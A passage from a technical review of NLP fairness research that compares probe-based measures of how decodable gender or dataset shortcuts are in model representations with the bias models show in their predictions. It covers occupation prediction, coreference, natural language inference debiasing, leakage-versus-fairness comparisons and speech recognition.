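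4. Compute the extrinsic metrics again and compare them with the earlier values.

The new layer learns from data in which gender predicts occupation, so using gender can improve its predictions, but it can use only the gender information that the encoder still provides. Orgad and colleagues call debiasing superficial if the extrinsic metrics improve while the encoder stays biased. They repeated the test with ten new layers for each encoder. The table below lists their results in order of compression and includes the encoder without fine-tuning. In every row, the classification layer learned from the original biographies.

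| Data used to fine-tune the encoder | Compression | TPR gap, correlation | TPR gap, sum | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.71 | 1.99 | 5.24 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.70 | 2.16 | 8.37 |
| Original | 4.12 | 0.78 | 2.48 | 9.70 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.81 | 2.59 | 10.91 |
| None | 10.12 | 0.84 | 3.09 | 12.02 |

These values come from the paper's appendix. The main table differs from it in three places, for instance in listing a sufficiency distance of 1.32 after subsampling. The appendix is more plausible, because the main table also shows much worse separation for the scrubbed model than for any other, by a factor of several, while the text describes that model as having the least restored bias.

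Most of the benefit of subsampling disappeared. The TPR-gap correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.70, reversing 87% of the original improvement, and 71% of the improvement in the sum of the gaps was also lost. The scrubbed model hardly changed. With the classification layers trained on the same data, ranking the five rows by compression now gives the same order as ranking them by summed TPR gaps or by sufficiency. The match is not perfect on other metrics. The encoder from subsampled data had the largest summed FPR gap of the four fine-tuned encoders, at 0.081, while the encoder from oversampled data had a gap of 0.068 despite more than twice the compression.

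So compression is better at predicting the bias that could return than the bias a model has now. This is useful to someone who plans to reuse a debiased encoder, since Orgad and colleagues warn that reuse could bring back bias that its developers thought they had removed. However, their test favours compression, because the new layer and the probe are both linear classifiers that learn from the same kind of frozen representation, so information that is easy for one to use should be easy for the other. The new layer also performs the original task, whereas an engineer would normally reuse an encoder for a different one.

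Studies of other debiasing methods disagree about how well the effect lasts. *GRADIEND* (2025) debiased several models and then fine-tuned them to resolve ambiguous pronouns, and GPT-2 lost the improvement. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) computed debiasing changes for the base versions of Llama and Mistral and applied them to versions later trained to follow instructions, where they still reduced bias strongly. But the bias scores in these experiments measure stereotyped associations and preferences, not unequal decisions about people. Neither study deliberately trained the debiased models on a task in which gender helps, as the retraining test does.

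### Coreference resolution

For their second task, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned a RoBERTa-based coreference system on OntoNotes, a collection of 625,000 sentences, and tested it on WinoBias. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that male pronouns refer to 80% of the entities in OntoNotes. The researchers debiased the data with two techniques that Zhao and colleagues had used together. Anonymisation removes names, which can reveal gender. Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each example with the genders swapped, so "my sister is taking a painting class" also appears with "my brother".

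The main extrinsic metric is the difference in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The researchers also treated each sentence as a classification problem so they could calculate the same nine metrics as for occupations. Linking the pronoun to the right occupation counts as a true positive, and linking it to the other one counts as a false positive.

| Training data | Compression | F1 difference | F1 difference after retraining |
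|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Anonymised | 2.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Augmented | 1.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.54 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Here decodability and bias moved in the same direction even before retraining. Augmentation reduced compression by about a quarter and the F1 difference by about two thirds, while slightly improving accuracy on OntoNotes. Most of the reduction remained after the researchers retrained the last part of the system on the original data. Anonymisation alone slightly raised compression. It had no significant effect on the F1 difference at first, but after retraining, the anonymised model was clearly more biased than the one trained on the original data.

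The baselines also differ from those for occupation prediction. Compression was below 1 for both a random network (0.83) and RoBERTa before fine-tuning (0.96). The probe could predict an occupation's stereotype only after the model had learned coreference from OntoNotes. Fine-tuning therefore added the information that the probe measures, whereas in occupation prediction it removed some. This may be one reason for the closer link. Another may be that the WinoBias probe predicts a stereotype rather than a real person's gender.

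### How strong the correlations are

Orgad and colleagues summarise the relationship between compression and a bias metric with R², the share of the metric's variation across models that a straight-line fit on compression accounts for. They repeated the occupation experiments with DeBERTa, a 2020 model with a similar design. "Before" and "after" mean before and after retraining.

| Metric | Occupations, before | Occupations, after | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | Coreference, before | Coreference, after |
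|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | – | – | – | – | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| TPR gap, sum | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| FPR gap, sum | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Precision gap, sum | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Independence | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Separation | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
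| TPR gap, correlation | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| FPR gap, correlation | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Precision gap, correlation | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

For occupations, compression explained at most 35% of the variation in any metric before retraining, and almost none of the variation in the TPR gap. Retraining raised most of these percentages, with sufficiency the highest at 57%. DeBERTa followed a similar pattern, but its highest percentage was only 25%. The paper describes the DeBERTa results as consistent with those for RoBERTa, but although most changes were in the same direction, their sizes differed.

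In coreference, the metrics based on correlations with the percentage of women had low values. Debiasing had little effect on these metrics in the first place. Augmentation more than halved the summed TPR gap but only lowered the correlation from 0.65 to 0.61. The percentages also came from US labour statistics, not from the training data. When Orgad and colleagues used labour statistics for the occupation task too, compression was no longer related to the TPR-gap correlation, and its relationship with the FPR-gap correlation after retraining became negative. They concluded that such metrics are less reliable.

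The high R² values for coreference are weaker evidence than they appear, because the 40 models used only four training sets and in practice form two groups, those with augmentation and those without. A straight line fits two well-separated groups closely even if the variables are unrelated within each group. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations shows that differences between the four training sets would produce an R² of about 0.79 for the F1 difference even if compression and bias were unrelated among models that share a training set. The reported R² is 0.82. The coreference result therefore shows little more than that augmentation lowered both compression and bias. The same calculation for sufficiency in the occupation task after retraining gives about 0.35, well below the reported 0.57, so there compression may also have reflected differences in bias between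 models with the same training data.

The design also does not establish that gender information causes the bias, because each debiasing strategy can change decodability and behaviour separately. Goldfarb-Tarrant, a co-author of the paper, later examined this in document retrieval systems with Rodriguez and colleagues (2024). *MultiContrievers* used null-space projection to remove gender from the representations, reducing compression to 1.4. The systems became worse at answering questions that require gender information, so they had been using it. But performance fell equally for questions about women and men, so the gap between them remained. The researchers attribute the gap to the questions or the document collection. They also report that null-space projection gave results equivalent to Orgad and colleagues' on the original tasks, which suggests that whether gender information causes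 the bias depends more on the task than on the removal method.

### Compression compared with association scores

Orgad and colleagues also calculated CEAT for every model, using the version about careers and families, the only one that detected bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning (with a score of 0.49). For occupation prediction, the fine-tuned models scored between 0.22 and 0.29 whatever their training data, and CEAT accounted for at most 8% of the variation in any bias metric. In coreference, it accounted for 25% to 36% of the variation in the F1 difference and the summed metrics before retraining, and almost none afterwards. Compression did better on nearly every metric, and they recommend it as the more reliable indicator. Other studies have also found that association scores predict behaviour poorly.

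One explanation in the paper is that CEAT doesn't isolate gender, since a name like "Sarah" also carries information about class and culture. Another is that the researchers measured compression on the same dataset as the extrinsic metrics, while CEAT used sentences from Reddit. Two of the researchers tested the second explanation in a follow-up, *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), by measuring compression in the retrained occupation models on WinoBias instead of the biographies. R² fell from 0.57 to 0.03 for sufficiency and from 0.45 to 0.00 for the summed TPR gap, and it didn't exceed 0.03 for any metric.

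Without the task's own data, compression was no better than CEAT. The probes for the two datasets also have different targets, so the difference in results may not come from the data alone. Either way, an engineer cannot measure a model's compression once on a convenient dataset and expect it to indicate bias on other tasks. This makes probing an encoder much less useful before its task has been chosen. Orgad and Belinkov advise measuring intrinsic bias on data closely related to the model's task and urge researchers to put more effort into extrinsic metrics.

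## Debiasing against dataset shortcuts and then probing the model

Debiasing for gender made gender harder to decode in some experiments and easier in others. Mendelson and Belinkov found a more consistent pattern with dataset shortcuts, which are surface features that correlate with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Their debiased models usually did better on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but the shortcut was easier to decode from the debiased model in 46 of 50 comparisons with a standard model. Someone who looked only at the probing results would have concluded that debiasing made the models worse.

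### The shortcuts and the tests for them

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It should answer "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "neutral" otherwise. Mendelson and Belinkov used two collections of such pairs, SNLI (about 570,000) and MNLI (about 430,000, from several genres). They also used FEVER, a similar dataset of about 180,000 claims, each paired with evidence that may support or refute it.

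In MNLI, when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is entailment 90% of the time, according to *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021). A model that relies on this overlap shortcut will infer from "the lawyer followed the judge" that "the judge followed the lawyer". The subsequence shortcut is a stricter version, in which the hypothesis repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise, as with the premise "the friend of the judge slept" and the hypothesis "the judge slept". Negation is a shortcut to "contradiction", partly because the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses often produced contradictions by negating the premise.

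HANS, a test set from 2019, contains only pairs with complete overlap, and in many of them the hypothesis does not follow. Mendelson and Belinkov report accuracy on these non-entailed pairs, where the shortcut always gives the wrong answer. For negation, they use test examples that a classifier cannot easily solve from the hypothesis or claim alone.

Their probes predict whether an example contains the shortcut, such as one of 27 negative words in the hypothesis. The researchers balanced the examples with and without the shortcut and measured the compression of a linear probe. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

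### How a weak model discourages the shortcut

Mendelson and Belinkov changed the loss, the quantity that training minimises, rather than the training data, as Orgad and colleagues had. All their methods use a weak model that can exploit the shortcut but do little else. Some weak models receive only features such as the share of words in common. Others are language models limited either by training on as few as 500 examples or by size. TinyBERT, for example, has 4.4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT, the main model.

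Debiased focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the weak model gets right. If the weak model gives the correct label probability p_b and the main model gives it probability p_m, the loss for that example is

$$-(1-p_b)^{\gamma} \log p_m$$

If γ = 2 and the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for one pair and 0.2 for another, their weights are 0.01 and 0.64. The second pair, on which the shortcut fails, therefore counts 64 times as much as the first. With γ = 4, it counts 4,096 times as much.

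Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities during training:

$$P(y) \propto p_b(y)\, p_m(y)$$

Suppose high overlap leads the weak model to give entailment a probability of 90% and contradiction 5%. If the correct answer is entailment, the product of the two models' probabilities is nearly right even when the main model gives every label equal probability, so training on the pair changes the main model little. If the correct answer is contradiction, the main model must give contradiction more than 18 times the probability of entailment before the product is higher for contradiction. After training, the main model makes predictions alone.

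Another method, confidence regularisation, trains the main model to copy an ordinary fine-tuned model, but with less confidence on examples that are easy for the weak model.

### More robust and more decodable

These are the results on MNLI. "Jointly" means that the weak and main models were trained at the same time. In the other rows, the weak model was trained first and then kept fixed.

| Method | Weak model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS accuracy |
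|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | None | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Focal loss, jointly | Shortcut features | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Product of experts, jointly | Shortcut features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | Few examples | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Focal loss | Few examples | 4.1 | 57.1% | 3.9 | 38.4% |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
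| Focal loss, jointly | TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Product of experts, jointly | TinyBERT | 4.2 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |

Every debiased model beat the standard one on HANS and had higher compression. With jointly trained focal loss and TinyBERT, overlap compression rose from 3.2 to 4.9 while accuracy on the hard cases rose from 38.9% to 74.0%. Standard fine-tuning had already made overlap easier to decode, since BERT's compression was only 1.9 beforehand. Mendelson and Belinkov also varied the strength of a single method, focal loss, by raising γ from 1 to 4. Compression increased for both overlap and subsequence, so the effect does not depend on comparing different methods.

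The increase was also fairly specific to the shortcut. Debiased models differed little from the standard one on nine general linguistic properties. Compression for verb tense, for example, went from 2.38 to 2.52. The debiased models are therefore unlikely to have simply kept more information of every kind.

Mendelson and Belinkov go further and conclude that the more successfully a method debiases predictions, the more accessible it makes the shortcut. They support this with correlations between decodability and the gain in robustness across debiased models. The last column below gives how large a correlation must be to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test with that number of models.

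| Shortcut | Dataset | Models | Correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 | 0.811 |
| Negation | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 | 0.754 |
| Negation | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 | 0.754 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 | 0.754 |
| Overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 | 0.707 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 | 0.754 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 | 0.707 |

None of the seven correlations is significant alone, although overlap on SNLI comes very close. They average about 0.50, which would be significant if they were independent, but the overlap and subsequence results for each dataset come from the same models. The ranking also fails in some cases. Confidence regularisation had the third-highest overlap compression on MNLI but the smallest gain on HANS. For negation on MNLI, three of the seven debiased models did slightly worse than the standard one on the hard examples,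 yet compression rose in all seven. The evidence that debiasing raises decodability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that more effective debiasing raises it more.

All four exceptions to the increase are on SNLI. Confidence regularisation and focal loss with a fixed TinyBERT lowered overlap compression from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1, respectively, and subsequence compression from 5.4 to 4.4 and 4.5. Both models still improved on HANS.

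In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the main finding with three loss-based methods but got the opposite result with their own. Their method acts directly on the representations, pulling together examples that share a label but differ in their shortcut features and pushing apart examples that have similar shortcut features but different labels. On MNLI, overlap compression fell from 3.29 to 2.79, while overall accuracy on HANS rose from 61.2% to 68.3%, a larger gain than with any of the other three methods. So a model can become more robust without the shortcut becoming easier to decode. However, a probe could still detect overlap with 85% accuracy, so the method was far from erasing it.

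### Features that a good model needs

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers should not expect every shortcut to disappear from a good model. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name in a film review does not change whether the review is positive, so a model can ignore the name. But a model needs the word "not" to recognize that the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", even though it would fail on other pairs if it looked only for negation.

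They express the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the first example's. An irrelevant feature scores low on both. A necessary feature has high necessity but low sufficiency, so it matters only in combination with the rest of the text.

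To estimate necessity, the researchers had a language model replace the feature in 20 examples and then labelled the results themselves. They obtained 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for an artificial punctuation mark. The overlap figure is disputable because replacing a shared word usually changes the hypothesis's meaning as well as the overlap. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". Changing the hypothesis to "The teacher paid the doctor" breaks the entailment, but changing "The actor" to "An actor" does not.

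Correlations in the data cannot show which features are necessary. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) demonstrates this with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. In such reviews, "pizza" can correlate with praise even though replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment, while negation can reverse the sentiment without being correlated with it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the task works.

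Joshi and colleagues first tested their explanation on sequences of ten numbers, using a small network trained from scratch. In one task, the correct label was 1 if the first two numbers matched, whether or not the sequence contained a 2. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the answer, so the network needed to detect it. The researchers then varied how strongly the presence of a 2 correlated with the label. As the correlation weakened, the presence of a 2 became less decodable in the first task but stayed highly decodable in the second, even with no correlation.

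They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and added two exclamation marks to a quarter of the examples, 90% of which were neutral. The table gives compression for this irrelevant feature and for two necessary ones. Subsampling balances the labels for each value of the feature, and Group-DRO adjusts the loss to focus on the group of examples the model handles worst.

| Training | Overlap | Negation | Exclamation marks |
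|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group-DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

The subsampling results fit the explanation well, since compression fell by almost four fifths for the exclamation marks and hardly changed for overlap and negation. The results for product of experts and focal loss fit less well, because these methods barely changed how easily a probe could decode a feature that the model had no reason to encode. Even after subsampling, a probe detected the exclamation marks with 97.7% accuracy, so an irrelevant feature can become harder to extract without disappearing.

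Necessity explains why overlap remained decodable, but not why it became *more* decodable. The formula for product of experts suggests a reason. If training succeeds completely, the product of the two models' outputs matches the true probabilities, so the main model's output must be proportional to

$$\frac{P(y \mid \text{whole example})}{p_b(y)}$$

Because the denominator depends on the shortcut, the main model may have to detect the shortcut to divide out its influence. It can avoid this if the shortcut is independent of all other evidence among examples with the same label, since the shortcut's contribution then cancels. Overlap does not meet this condition, because what it implies depends on word order and grammar. Lyu and colleagues similarly describe existing methods as adjusting how the label depends on the shortcut without removing the shortcut from the representation. None of these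 studies tested whether this correction causes the rise in compression.

In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues used null-space projection to remove features from the representations. Removing the exclamation-mark feature had little effect on accuracy. Removing the overlap feature took about 300 rounds and sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments, which are the kind of example debiasing is supposed to help with. This supports the claim that the model needs the overlap feature, but each round deletes a direction, so 300 rounds may also have removed other useful information.

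Joshi and colleagues also question how well HANS measures reliance on overlap. RoBERTa correctly classified 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of the non-entailed, high-overlap pairs in MNLI's test data. Many HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model can therefore improve on HANS by learning new grammar, and that learning might also make overlap more useful to encode.

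### Which feature a model will rely on

Decodability can be informative about behaviour when researchers measure it before fine-tuning and compare the shortcut's decodability with that of the feature the model should use instead. Lovering and colleagues built 20 small datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one of them, the correct feature was subject-verb agreement, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. At first, the two features always occurred together in the training data. The researchers then added counterexamples, which were ungrammatical sentences that contained the shortcut, and recorded how many the model needed before it stopped making errors.

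They measured decodability by code length, as in compression, and divided the shortcut's code length by that of the correct feature. A high ratio means the correct feature is relatively easy to extract. The higher the ratio, the fewer counterexamples the models needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the correct feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models sometimes learned it without any counterexamples. In most cases the ratio also predicted behaviour better than the decodability of either feature alone. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later tested the idea on models trained by reward and found that they also favour features that are easier to extract.

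There are two reasons for caution in applying this to probes. Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model when they computed code lengths, rather than probing frozen representations, and they note that they did not establish causation. Still, their result is compatible with Mendelson and Belinkov's. If a shortcut is easy to extract before a model learns a task, the model is more likely to use it. How well the shortcut can be decoded after debiasing depends instead on whether keeping it was useful for the training objective.

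A model that stops relying on one shortcut may also start relying on another. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks with two shortcuts each and debiased BERT against only one of them. They measured how often predictions agreed with each shortcut, where 0.5 means the shortcut had no influence. In a task that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, debiasing with product of experts reduced agreement with the targeted shortcut from 0.92 to 0.48. Agreement with the hidden shortcut rose from 0.73 to 1.00, and accuracy on examples without either shortcut stayed at chance, about 50%.

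Reweighting the examples had similar effects, and both methods increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation did so in only three. In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues removed the hidden shortcut from the data. Debiasing then helped BERT learn the easiest of three number-sequence tasks, which was to compare the first number in each sequence. Product of experts raised accuracy on this task from 87% to 95%. Debiasing still did not enable BERT to learn the common-sense task. Ravichander and colleagues studied predictions instead of probes, and a probe for the targeted shortcut would not have revealed that the model had switched to another. *DBR* (2025) still called it unclear whether debiased models depend less on superficial features.

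### Why gender gave a different pattern

Orgad and colleagues noted that their results differed from those for shortcuts and left explaining the difference to future work. The table shows how the experiments differ in feature, debiasing method and task, and gives compression before and after each change. Since the models and probing data vary, only the changes within a cell are comparable.

| Feature and task | Does the correct label depend on it? | Standard fine-tuning | Debiasing through the data | Debiasing through the loss |
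|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, MNLI | Yes, with other features | 1.9 → 3.2 | 3.5 → 3.6 | 3.2 → 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Exclamation marks, MNLI | No | – | 47.6 → 10.2 | 47.6 → 14.7 to 48.5 |
| Gender, occupations | No | 10.12 → 4.12 | 4.12 → 1.70 to 8.52 | – |
| Occupational stereotype, coreference | No | 0.96 → 1.98 | 1.98 → 1.50 to 2.07 | – |

The difference depends partly on whether the task needs the feature. Changing "she" to "he" in a surgeon's biography does not change the person's occupation, so gender is more like the exclamation marks than like negation. This suggests that balancing the data should make gender less decodable. Counterfactual augmentation did make stereotypes less decodable in coreference, but in occupation prediction, subsampling lowered compression only slightly, and oversampling doubled it. This may be because RoBERTa already encoded gender strongly before it was trained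 on the task, whereas Joshi and colleagues' small network was trained from scratch. Training on balanced data does not reward a model for using gender, but it does not reward discarding it either.

Whether a method changes the data or the loss also matters, but it seems to matter less than what the method encourages the model to encode. For overlap, subsampling left compression almost unchanged, while the loss-based methods in the same experiment raised it. For the exclamation marks, subsampling lowered compression far more than product of experts did. But results also varied among methods of the same type. Group-DRO, which changes the loss, gave the highest compression for overlap but one of the lowest for the exclamation marks. Lyu and colleagues' method, also loss-based, lowered compression for overlap. Among the data-based methods, scrubbing and oversampling changed compression for gender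 in opposite directions.

Debiasing the data does not necessarily change a model's behaviour more thoroughly. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted training data to reduce thousands of correlations between single words and labels. The trained models still showed the corresponding biases, and biases involving pairs of words got worse.

There is less evidence on whether social bias itself differs from shortcut bias. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) applied one method to both kinds of data, deleting the smaller components of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The method worked best on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups can act as a shortcut to the label "toxic". There it reduced the gap by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while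 the effects on MNLI and FEVER were more modest. These results are consistent with irrelevant features being easier to separate from the task than necessary ones, but they do not show how decodable the features remained.

Only one of these explanations, the task's need for the feature, has had a controlled test, which Joshi and colleagues ran on number sequences. The features in their RoBERTa experiment differ in many other ways. For example, a pair of exclamation marks is much easier to detect than overlap between two sentences. Researchers have compared debiasing methods on the same shortcut, but none of these studies applied debiased focal loss or product of experts to the gender tasks and then probed the result. That experiment would be simple to run on Bias in Bios, using a weak model that predicts occupation from gender alone. If gender became easier to decode while the TPR gap shrank,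 the choice of debiasing method would explain much of the contrast with Orgad and colleagues' results.

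## Comparing leakage and fairness across many models

Researchers have also tested the link by comparing many models to see whether those with more decodable attributes are less fair. Shen and colleagues did this for eight training methods and found almost no relationship between leakage and fairness. Researchers working on speech and translation found strong correlations, but the models that encoded gender better tended to do better for women. The disagreement comes partly from the tasks, because a translation system sometimes needs a speaker's gender to produce a correct sentence, while a system that predicts occupations never does.

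### Eight training methods

Shen and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad. The protected attribute is whether the tweet resembles African American English or Standard American English, a rough proxy for the author's ethnicity. The 100,000 training tweets are artificially skewed so that 80% of those in African American English are happy and 80% of those in Standard American English are sad. The test set contains equal numbers of all four combinations, so a model that has learned the skew makes many errors on it. The second task is occupation prediction on Bias in Bios, with gender as the protected attribute.

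For each task, all the methods start from the same frozen representations and train a small network on top of them, whose last hidden layer the attacker receives. The methods are:

- Standard training reduces errors on the task and ignores the attribute.
- Null-space projection deletes the directions that linear probes rely on.
- Adversarial training uses three discriminators, with a constraint that makes them rely on different aspects of the representation.
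- FairBatch changes how often training samples each group, in order to shrink the differences in performance.
- EO-GLB adjusts the loss to reduce differences between groups within each class.
- The gated model receives the attribute as an input and learns from balanced data.
- The overall contrastive method pulls together representations that share a label and pushes apart those from the same group, which mixes the groups.
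- The within-label contrastive method mixes the groups only among examples with the same label.

Fairness in the table is 100 minus the root mean square of the TPR gaps across classes, in percentage points, so 100 means no gap.

| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.9% | 61.2 | 98.0% | 85.1 |
| Null-space projection | 86.7% | 85.6 | 97.6% | 88.6 |
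| Adversarial | 78.8% | 90.4 | 88.6% | 90.6 |
| FairBatch | 88.4% | 90.6 | 98.0% | 89.5 |
| EO-GLB | 85.7% | 90.1 | 97.2% | 88.4 |
| Gated | 100.0% | 90.1 | 100.0% | 90.4 |
| Contrastive, overall | 54.2% | 88.1 | 76.3% | 84.3 |
| Contrastive, within labels | 80.1% | 84.1 | 84.9% | 85.2 |

On tweets, the gated model and the overall contrastive method were at opposite ends of the leakage scale, yet both had a gap of 10 to 12 points. The standard model had leakage between the two and a gap of 39 points. FairBatch removed most of that gap without lowering leakage. The gated model was the most accurate of the eight on both tasks.

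Low leakage did not guarantee fairness either. On biographies, the overall contrastive method had the lowest leakage but also the lowest fairness, slightly below that of standard training. Shen and colleagues suspect that contrastive methods work poorly with 28 occupations, and the method's fairness was competitive in a version of the task with only two. Its poor result on biographies may therefore have little to do with leakage.

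### A model that receives the attribute

The gated model is the most informative of the eight because its leakage is complete by design. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) introduced it in *Balancing out Bias*, arguing that groups use language differently, so a model may need to interpret the same words differently depending on who wrote them. The model has one shared encoder for all texts and a separate encoder for each group. The attribute determines which group encoder processes a text, and the classification layer receives the output of both the shared encoder and that group encoder.

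Han and colleagues tested the gate with and without balanced training, which discards tweets until the dialect no longer predicts the sentiment. These are the resulting gaps on tweets, in percentage points:

| | Skewed training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 31.0 | 21.5 |
| With the gate | 65.2 | 13.8 |

Adding the gate more than doubled the gap when dialect predicted sentiment in the training data, and cut the gap by about a third when dialect did not. Both gated models receive the attribute, so leakage cannot explain why one has almost five times the gap of the other. An ungated model with even more parameters than the gated model had a gap of 20.9, so the improvement with balanced data did not come from the gated model's greater size.

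After the gated model had learned from the skewed data, the researchers also replaced the output of the correct group encoder with a mixture of both encoders' outputs, without retraining the model. They chose the mixture weights on separate data. The opposite group's encoder contributed 64% of the mixture for one group and 99% for the other. The gap fell from 65.2 to 7.1 points, and accuracy rose from 64.8% to 73.5%. The representation still depended on the author's dialect, but now in a way that offset the skew.

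On biographies, the gate had a smaller effect. It raised the gap from 16.0 to 19.2 points with the original data and lowered it from 9.7 to 9.2 with balanced data. Its main practical drawback is that the basic form requires each person's group as an input when making a prediction.

### How much the two correlations show

Shen and colleagues measured the correlation between representational fairness, which is high when leakage is low, and the fairness of the models' predictions. It was 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. If low leakage made models fairer, both correlations would be clearly positive. On biographies, models with more leakage were slightly fairer.

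These numbers come from little data. The researchers trained each method five times and sorted the eight methods into five groups, such as the two contrastive ones. They then fitted a normal distribution to each group's results and drew 20,000 random points from it. These 100,000 points add no information to the 40 training runs, and runs of the same method are not independent tests of whether leakage matters. If the five groups counted as five independent observations, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.87 to 0.90 for tweets and from −0.92 to 0.82 for biographies, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

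The correlations also depend on which methods are compared. Across the eight averages in the table, they are 0.10 for tweets and −0.58 for biographies, and neither reaches the size of about 0.71 needed for significance. Leaving out the standard model changes the value for tweets to −0.22. Shen and colleagues also tuned every method for the best combination of accuracy and fairness. This left the seven debiased models within seven points of each other in fairness on tweets, so there was little variation for leakage to explain.

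The two measures also don't match, because the attacker predicts the attribute across the whole population, whereas only decodability among people with the same label limits the TPR gap. Based on the paper's counts of women and men in each occupation, guessing a person's gender from occupation alone could be 63% accurate, compared with 54% for always guessing "man", so even a perfect occupation classifier would leak some gender information.

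Leakage is also only a lower bound on the information an attacker could recover, as Shen and colleagues note. They tried nine attacker architectures on tweets, and accuracy ranged only from 84.8% to 87.9%, with the linear attacker the weakest. But they ran this check on the standard model, which was not trained to hide the attribute. The overall contrastive method's 54.2% is less certain. If no attacker could do better, the shares of tweets labelled happy could differ between dialects by at most 8.4 points. But the method's TPR gap is 11.9 points, and the shares would differ by that much if the gap came entirely from labelling too many tweets happy in one dialect and too many sad in the other. So either some of the gap has a different source or a better attacker would find more information.

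The table is therefore better evidence for particular counterexamples, such as the gated model, than for the absence of a correlation. Estimating how leakage and fairness usually relate would require comparing many more methods.

### Speech recognition in 19 languages

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, compared languages instead of training methods. They tested two speech recognition models, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T, on recordings in 19 languages. For most languages, they measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of the correct transcript. Their measure of the gender gap is

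$$E = 100 \times \frac{\text{error rate for women} - \text{error rate for men}}{\text{error rate for men}}$$

A positive value means the model makes more errors for women than for men, and a negative value means the reverse. Both occurred often, and on two of the three datasets the models recognised women's speech better on average.

The researchers probed Whisper to see whether decodability could explain the gaps. They used one dataset, Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud and state their own gender. They trained a separate linear probe for each position in the encoder's output and averaged the F1 scores over the positions that contain speech. Across the 19 languages, the correlation between this average and E was −0.65 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.85 to −0.28). Whisper tended to do relatively better for women in languages where gender was easier to decode.

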